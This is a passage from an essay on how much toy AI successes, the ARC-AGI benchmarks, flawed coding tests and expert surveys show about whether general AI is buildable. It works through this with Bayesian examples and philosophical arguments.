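This obstacle was real, but the task is easy for a network with a layer of units between the inputs and the output. In the 1980s researchers found good ways to train networks with several layers, and today's language models are distant descendants of Rosenblatt's machine. Minsky and Papert's proof was much more useful than a remark about monkeys would have been, because it showed what had to change.

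### Common sense as the obstacle

Dreyfus did name obstacles, and critics tested some of them. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his argument that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. He also complained, more seriously, that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert was right about ping-pong. A researcher at Bell Labs built a robot player in the 1980s, and in 2024 one from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people of varying skill.

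Dreyfus's more important obstacle was common sense, the vast background of ordinary knowledge that people leave unstated. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* reports that he, like many AI experts before and after him, saw it as the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum. A lack of common sense explains SHRDLU's trouble with ownership very well. Bar-Hillel had given an even simpler example in 1960, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds that "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need something like a universal encyclopedia to choose the right meaning, and he considered supplying one too fanciful to discuss.

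This obstacle now looks much smaller than it did. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on an example of Winograd's. The reader is told that city councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and has to say who "they" are. Swapping the verb changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough. By about 2020 language models were getting more than 90 per cent of such questions right, although nobody had written them the kind of encyclopedia Bar-Hillel imagined. Some of the people who developed the test deny that this shows common sense, because a model may be picking up patterns in how people use words. That is a fair reason to want harder tests, but Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel didn't expect machines to get this far without first overcoming the obstacle.

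### An ideal agent and some parrots

The argument about first steps also came up on the forum LessWrong. In *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, George3d6 (2019) argued that the world already has more than seven billion general intelligences, most of whom will work for less than two dollars an hour. He doubted that building artificial ones would help much, or that anyone could define intelligence. A commenter replied that AIXI already provided a definition.

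AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in the early 2000s. It acts in an unknown environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 1/2*ⁿ*. A 10-bit program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, averaged over all the programs by weight. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs, some of them never finish running, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones.

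The commenter said that people had approximated AIXI by Monte Carlo methods, which replace an impossible calculation with random samples. The resulting agents showed some intelligent behaviour, so the commenter concluded that "the formalism basically works", but said this approximation was not a good path to AGI.

George3d6 asked why some intelligent behaviour in a system should prove that the approach behind it is useful at all. People can use pheromones to get an ant to perform certain "intelligent" tasks, and food to train a dog or a parrot. African parrots can learn simple language tasks, but nobody concludes that a language system made of parrots is worth developing.

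#### What the approximation learned

The experiment behind this exchange was more impressive than either side made it sound. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) simplifies AIXI in two ways. Its agent considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, usually 96, rather than every program. It also samples possible futures instead of examining them all, and spends more time on the promising ones.

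The agent had to tackle nine small problems without being told the rules. These included three simple mazes, noughts and crosses, a poker game with only three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeated rock after winning with it. The agent also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings.

In the remaining two problems, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 points and finding the gold earns 10, at least in the simpler version. The agent can also pay one point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. If it opens a door at random, it should expect to lose 45 points. If it has listened once and opens the door that seems safe, it can expect

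0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

points, which is still a loss. After hearing the tiger twice on the same side, it can be about 97 per cent sure, and opening the other door is worth about 6.7 points. The agent therefore has to learn from experience that it should pay for information, and how much to buy. In the harder version it also has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door.

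With enough practice and computing time, the agent played close to perfectly on all eight problems other than Pac-Man, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs. Noughts and crosses shows how it coped with combinatorial explosion. Since it didn't know which boards could follow which moves, a complete search nine moves ahead would have covered up to

(9 × 19,683)⁹ ≈ 10⁴⁷

sequences of moves and boards. Sampling 2,500 futures at each move was enough, though it needed half a million moves of experience first. On Pac-Man it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

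Veness and colleagues were optimistic that the agent would improve with more computing power, but they said it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Real images are far too large for the 96 bits the agent used as context. Those bits covered fewer than four turns of Pac-Man, at 26 bits a turn, and wouldn't cover even the first row of a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots, which has 10,000 bits. The agent could have used more bits, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible contexts, and the agent can need vast amounts of experience to learn what follows each one.

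The agent was also less general than it seems from a list of nine problems. The same method applied to all nine, but the agent learned each one from scratch, with settings the researchers chose separately for each. What it learned on one problem, such as poker, didn't help it with another, such as Pac-Man.

#### Which side was right

The parrot comparison is only partly fair, because AIXI comes with proofs that the ideal agent would do well in any computable environment. That gives at least some reason to expect a closer approximation to do better, whereas no theory implies that a parrot would learn philosophy in a bigger cage. The commenter also had a good answer to people who thought AIXI was worthless because nobody could compute it. Engineers approximate integrals every day, even though adding one up exactly would take infinitely many steps.

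However, approximating an integral usually takes little computation, and nobody has shown that the same is true of approximating AIXI outside small worlds. George3d6 was right that a few successes in small worlds can't show this. The two sides disagreed less than they thought, since the commenter claimed only that the definition made sense and could guide a working program, and the experiment supports that claim.

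### How much a toy success is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives even odds to the claim that AGI is buildable on computers, and then hears that a program has succeeded at a toy task. If AGI is buildable, a success like this was to be expected, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. But it was also likely if AGI isn't buildable, because researchers choose tasks that are small enough for their programs. Say that it had a probability of 0.8 in that case. She should now give the claim a probability of

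0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

or about 54 per cent. That is more than nothing, but it shouldn't make anybody invest her savings.

A failure would have been much more informative. It had a probability of 0.05 if AGI is buildable and 0.2 if it isn't, so it would have lowered her confidence that AGI is buildable to 20 per cent. If computers couldn't even stack imaginary blocks, that would be a good reason to doubt that they could ever do everything people can.

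A better experiment is a transfer test. The builders stop changing the system, and somebody else gives it tasks of a kind they didn't prepare it for, which bring back the difficulties that the toy setting removed. For SHRDLU this might have meant questions about a kitchen. If AGI isn't buildable, something must stop programs from extending in this way, so a pass is very unlikely. Suppose a pass has a probability of 0.5 if AGI is buildable and 0.05 if it isn't. Starting again from even odds, a pass takes her to

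0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

or about 91 per cent, while a failure takes her down to 34 per cent.

The figure of 0.5 would suit a fairly promising system, but not a program from 1970, because nearly every early design was going to fail even if AGI can be built. If SHRDLU's chance of failing was 0.99 if AGI can be built and 0.999 if it can't, its failure lowers her probability from 50 per cent to 49.8. Critics who cite SHRDLU as evidence that AGI can't be built therefore also overrate a toy system. Its failure is much stronger evidence against the claim that hand-written rules of that kind would lead to AGI.

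#### Ten toys

Early AI had many other successes. Before SHRDLU, researchers at MIT had written programs that solved calculus problems, algebra problems stated in English, and geometric analogies from intelligence tests. One success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. An optimist might multiply the ratios for ten successes to get about 5.6, which would raise someone's confidence from 50 to 85 per cent.

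But the successes weren't independent. The programs came from people with similar ideas, they mostly relied on hand-written rules, and each dealt with a subject that its author could write down almost completely. In the extreme case, methods of this kind work either on all small, tidy subjects or on none. Once the first program works, the other nine are then certain to work whether or not AGI is buildable, so the ratio for all ten is still only 1.19 and the probability stays at 54 per cent.

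Real programs probably fall somewhere in between, but a new toy adds much more evidence when it overcomes a weakness that earlier toys shared. Researchers in 1975 would have learned more from one program that acquired its own word meanings than from another ten with meanings written by hand. The problem is worse because researchers publish the demonstrations that work, and most readers never hear about the others.

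### How something could possibly happen

Toy examples are more useful for explaining how something could be possible than for estimating how probable it is. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray distinguished explaining why something had to happen from explaining how it could possibly have happened, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. In his example, a radio commentator reports that a baseball player has caught a ball high up against a twenty-foot fence. Listeners who know the height of the fence think this is impossible until they learn that the player climbed a ladder at the back of the field. The ladder doesn't explain why he had to catch the ball, but learning about it removes their reason for thinking he couldn't have.

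Scientists often use toy models in this way. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved a coin only if less than a modest share of its neighbours, such as a third, were of its own kind. The board soon separated into large areas of one kind, although the rule never required most of a coin's neighbours to match it. Schelling had shown that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, but not that they had done so in Chicago, where landlords, banks and the law also played a part.

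The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that people can learn from such models because they sometimes have good reason to think something impossible, and a model can remove that reason. On this view, a toy's value depends on whether anybody had a serious argument that it couldn't work. SHRDLU counted against the view that a machine could never use its surroundings to work out what an ambiguous sentence meant, and the AIXI experiment counted against the view that an uncomputable ideal is useless to engineers. Neither is much evidence against the position of someone like Kelly, who accepts that computers could reproduce thought but objects to the cost.

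Extending a toy result to a full-scale system also requires showing how the difficulty grows with size. Schelling's coins are easy to add, and a board with a million of them behaves much like a small one. SHRDLU, by contrast, needed new hand-written rules for every subject, and those rules depended on one another. A toy can show that a mechanism produces an effect in a small world, and measurements on a series of larger worlds can show whether it continues to do so. Researchers who report only their smallest case leave out those measurements, which are the evidence their critics most want.

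### Partial specimens

The LessWrong comments on *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* eventually turned to religion. The post's author wrote of "AGI God converts" and accused a critic of religious thinking for recommending Yudkowsky's essays. He compared his own argument to pointing out that planes have flown through the clouds, satellites have photographed space, and nobody has found any gods. He admitted that this was "a stupid argument" that proved nothing by itself, but thought it worth making when everyone around believes in God.

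The comparison has the same fault as the one with leprechauns, since planes and satellites search for something that is supposed to exist already. It also leaves out toy AI systems. Believers in leprechauns can't produce a small man who turns half invisible, or who vanishes only when the room is tidy. If they could, biologists would want to test whether he could also vanish in an untidy room. AI researchers have been able to run experiments of this kind on toy systems since the 1950s.

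A partial specimen can mislead people, as did the fake mermaids that craftsmen made from monkeys and fish. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a supposed chess-playing machine at the court in Vienna, and for decades it beat most of its opponents. A man was hidden inside the cabinet, and anybody could have exposed the fraud by opening the right door.

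## Whether present-day systems have outgrown the toy stage

A system that passes a transfer test, succeeding at tasks nobody prepared it for, is no longer a toy. SHRDLU never had to answer questions about a kitchen, but people ask present-day AI systems many questions that the builders never saw. A transfer test is harder to run now than it was in 1970, when anyone could read SHRDLU's rules and see which sentences Winograd had prepared it for. Companies now train their models on a large part of the public internet and keep most of the details secret, so a task that looks new to an examiner may have been in the training data.

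### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, who thinks people have generality but not universality, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce almost any level of it by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Skill produced this way shows very little about how the system would do at anything else.

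Suppose two women speak Italian equally well, but one learned it in six months and the other took twelve years. A company that needs an Italian speaker can hire either. If it needs someone to learn Hungarian before going to Budapest next spring, it should choose the first.

With the paper, Chollet released a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

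For years, computers could solve few of the puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of them by searching through combinations of hand-written steps. Language models that answered straight away did badly, however large they were, and progress came only with models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

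The foundation doubts that such scores still measure what Chollet wanted them to. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This matches the test's colour code, but the prompt neither gave the code nor named the test. The puzzles must have been common in the model's training data. A company can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The model can then solve secret puzzles because it has practised on very similar ones. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

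### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of real objects. They checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the first. They also treated two games as too similar if one program that solved both could be half as long as two separate programs combined.

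The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule used at the launch:

score for a level = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. Thinking doesn't count as a move. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the words "Humans score 100%". People did solve every game, but an ordinary player would score below 100 per cent under the rule used for machines. A player who needed 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best player, for example, would score (1/1.5)², or 44 per cent.

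The best model at the launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. The foundation planned to stop any model that used five times the human number of moves, so a finished level would earn at least (1/5)², or 4 per cent. With that limit in place, 0.37 per cent means that the model finished levels worth at most about 9 per cent of the total. It was therefore failing the games, not just losing points under the squared formula for solving them slowly. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, 0.50 per cent, after the foundation revised its paper in April.

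A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a task. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one of the games with a harness made by hand for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill behind the first result came from whoever wrote the harness, so that score alone would have overstated the model's ability.

#### From half a per cent to 99.9

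Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Date of report | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | ARC Prize's standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | ARC Prize's standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | ARC Prize's standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ARC Prize's standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

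The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which explains the difference between the harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. A model can carry notes it chooses to write from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its company designed. With it, Astra keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history to make room for more.

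TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. With OpenAI's memory features, it rose from 38.3 to 99.9 per cent, although the 38.3 comes from OpenAI's own run. Both improvements are large, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's success.

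Using memory features doesn't seem to be cheating, since a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago without having to choose which thoughts to keep. Chollet draws a similar line in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

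Astra also used few moves. ARC Prize compared it with the median number of moves among the people who finished each level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96 per cent of levels. Leaving out people who gave up makes the human figure look better, so the comparison is not biased in Astra's favour. The foundation had wrongly expected people to keep their advantage in moves even after machines could finish the games. Because the examiners didn't expect this result, it is stronger evidence than a toy success, which the builder usually expects.

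ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and most real problems have neither.

#### Practice on similar games

Counting moves measures how much a model has to learn within a game, but not how many similar games it practised on beforehand. Any model released after March 2026 could have had such practice, because the games' format was public by then.

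There is some evidence that this helped Opus 5. Guanghan Ning keeps a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, and Opus 5 improved over its predecessor by much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though The Decoder notes that his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out about six months after ARC-AGI-3.

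Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives even odds to the claim that AGI is reachable by present methods. She thinks a score like Astra's had a 60 per cent chance of appearing by now if the claim is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The score should take her from 50 to 75 per cent. If she then decides that practice on similar games gave it a 50 per cent chance even if the claim is false, she should go only to

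0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55

or about 55 per cent. So the value of the score depends heavily on training data that only the companies can inspect.

### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a Nature commentary that AI systems were already generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument and quotes much of it.

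They start from a common definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't think there is a sharp threshold, but people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge whether a person understands by what she says and which problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and they think we should judge machines in the same way. By that standard, they say, current models do as well as human experts on many tasks, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

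If some present-day systems already have general intelligence, humans are no longer the only example of it. The argument from human brains leaves open whether software can do what brains do. An existing program that did so would settle that question and show that present methods can produce AGI.

The ARC-AGI-3 launch came a month later and made the commentary's conclusion harder to defend. A system that does almost all human cognitive tasks should be able to pick up a game that untrained people learn in a few minutes. Chen and his colleagues could say that "almost all" leaves room for an exception. Astra has since removed that exception, so the evidence for their conclusion is stronger now than when they reached it.

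They also disagree with Chollet about learning. In reply to the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do, they say that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is just as good as one who took one year. That is true of playing chess, but people also learn unfamiliar things from a few examples, at work and elsewhere, so a system that couldn't do this would fail at some of the tasks in their own definition.

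The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, notices another problem with the definition. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to require abilities that involve a body. They mention Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Story's objection is fair, though Chen and his colleagues could answer it by saying at the start that their list of cognitive tasks excludes movement.

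They grant that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but say that an oracle that answers only when asked could still be intelligent. Another commenter, Will Conner, replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and that they never argue against this possibility. Although someone still has to start the game, ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this ability because the player has to work out what counts as winning.

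#### Looking up the answers

Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, rejects judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, a big enough table could list a good reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

No one could build such a table. With 27 symbols to choose from, there are

27¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³

possible messages of a hundred characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says this is beside the point, because he only wants to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. On a definition of AGI by performance, though, the table would count as AGI if it existed. Since it can't exist, any real program that answers well across the whole range must be doing something other than looking up replies.

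Maudlin's other, more useful point is that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another, depending on what else we know. Someone in a grocery can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if she knows that the shop also sells wax fruit. When a person passes an exam in medicine, we can infer a great deal about her other abilities because we know what people are like, but a model that passes the same exam might lack abilities that every doctor has. So we have good reason to test models on more things than we would test a person on, and Chen and his colleagues are wrong if they think any such difference in treatment is bias.

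### Faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith think the tests are too flawed to support claims like the one in Nature. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models, and the best systems reached about 80 per cent.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, apparently because the solutions were in their training data.

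The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set. Tests that reject correct programs also lower models' scores, while memorised solutions raise them. So the audit shows that the scores are unreliable, but not whether they are too high overall, or by how much.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out in 2025, while similar models scored above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder.

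Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asked a model to supply it. Some commercial models could guess the missing answer. Knowing the subject helps little with this, because an examiner can invent wrong answers in many ways, so the models had most likely seen the question before. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which found no method that reliably detects such exposure.

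Other scores are misleading even without a leak. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If twenty versions are equally good, one will still score highest by luck, and its score will be too high. Landgrebe and Smith attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

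All of this bears on the claim that present methods can reach AGI. Landgrebe and Smith say that faulty tests weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence against it, and that the audits don't confirm their own argument that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines would fail if examiners used fresh material and kept it out of the training data, because they think machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3's private games come fairly close to such a test, and Astra passed them in September, before their essay appeared. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that small games with fixed rules are nothing like the open world, and ARC Prize more or less agrees. But then their prediction would have to be about open-ended tasks, not about any material missing from the training data.

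### Research without a known answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out a long task by themselves, on work much less like a game. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions had no answer that a computer could check. The papers were still unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the training data.

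The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same result.

This failure is more informative than a low score on a puzzle, because deciding which experiments are worth running is a large part of what researchers do. But there were only two cases. If such agents succeeded 30 per cent of the time, they would fail twice in a row with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or about one half. If they succeeded 90 per cent of the time, that probability would be only 1 per cent. So the results are strong evidence against the view that the agents are reliable researchers, but hardly any evidence against the view that they sometimes succeed. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them stricter.

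The study, like the SWE-bench audit, is relevant only to the claim about present methods. People can do open-ended research, so a physical system can do it, and the failure of two models from one summer is very little evidence that no software ever will.

### Whether there is a single scale

Both sides tend to assume that systems lie on a scale, with toys at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, denies that such a scale exists. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are a vast number of goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against one another.

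Suppose a machine scores 95 for mathematics, 90 for writing and 20 for running a long project, while a woman scores 50, 60 and 80. If all three count equally, the machine has the higher average, about 68 to 63. If running a project counts double, the woman wins by about 68 to 56, even though the machine hasn't changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some things with mistakes that hardly any person would make. A silly mistake is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. A high IQ test score is also poor evidence that a system has it, because people who score well tend to have other abilities that a machine with the same score may lack.

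This objection applies to one way of arguing about present methods. The first-step fallacy is much easier to commit if you assume that every improvement moves a system up a single scale of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" until it was like human intelligence. If there is no such scale, a system could keep improving for decades at what it already does well without ever learning to run a project.

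It does not count against the other two claims, or against the idea of AGI as a system that matches people at nearly everything they do. A machine that did at least as well as the woman at all three tasks would score at least as high as her under any weighting. People would disagree only about systems that match humans at most things and fail badly at a few, as present-day systems do.

### What experts expect

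In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people who know the field. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 per cent said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

The respondents chose to take part, and about two-thirds worked at universities, so they may not be typical of the field. They also answered before any of the models in the table existed. The survey's wording matters more, because "scaling up" usually means using more data, more computing power and larger models. Someone could doubt that this is enough and still expect present methods to succeed with better memory or a new way of training. The survey therefore counts against the claim that scaling up present methods will be enough, but it didn't cover whether people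 could ever build AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to that question in April and May 2026, when it surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published that June, reports a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

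The institute's standard for AGI is high. The system has to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so it could match an ordinary person at nearly everything and still fall short. The 2050 date is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

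0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40 per cent.

The two surveys' answers are compatible. A person could think that AGI can probably be built on computers and also that making today's models bigger probably won't be enough.

The institute asked what the panel will agree on, so no one else has to decide whether AGI has arrived. But the panel could agree and be wrong, or a system could meet the standard while half the panel still denied it.

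Forecasts like these are very different from a sighting. The Mbuti hunters who described the okapi had seen it, so a stranger who believed them learned something she couldn't have worked out herself. The experts on the panel are inferring what 2050 will be like from test scores, the history of the field and the example of human beings, and most of this evidence is available to everyone. Someone who has already taken it into account shouldn't count it again because a hundred experts have looked at it too. She should still give their opinions some weight, since they may know things she doesn't or be better at judging what the evidence means.

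People who have used GPT-6 Astra and say that it is AGI are more like witnesses, because they have watched it work. Their critics have used it too but disagree with them about what it is, just as people could disagree about what the okapi was when they had only strips of its skin.
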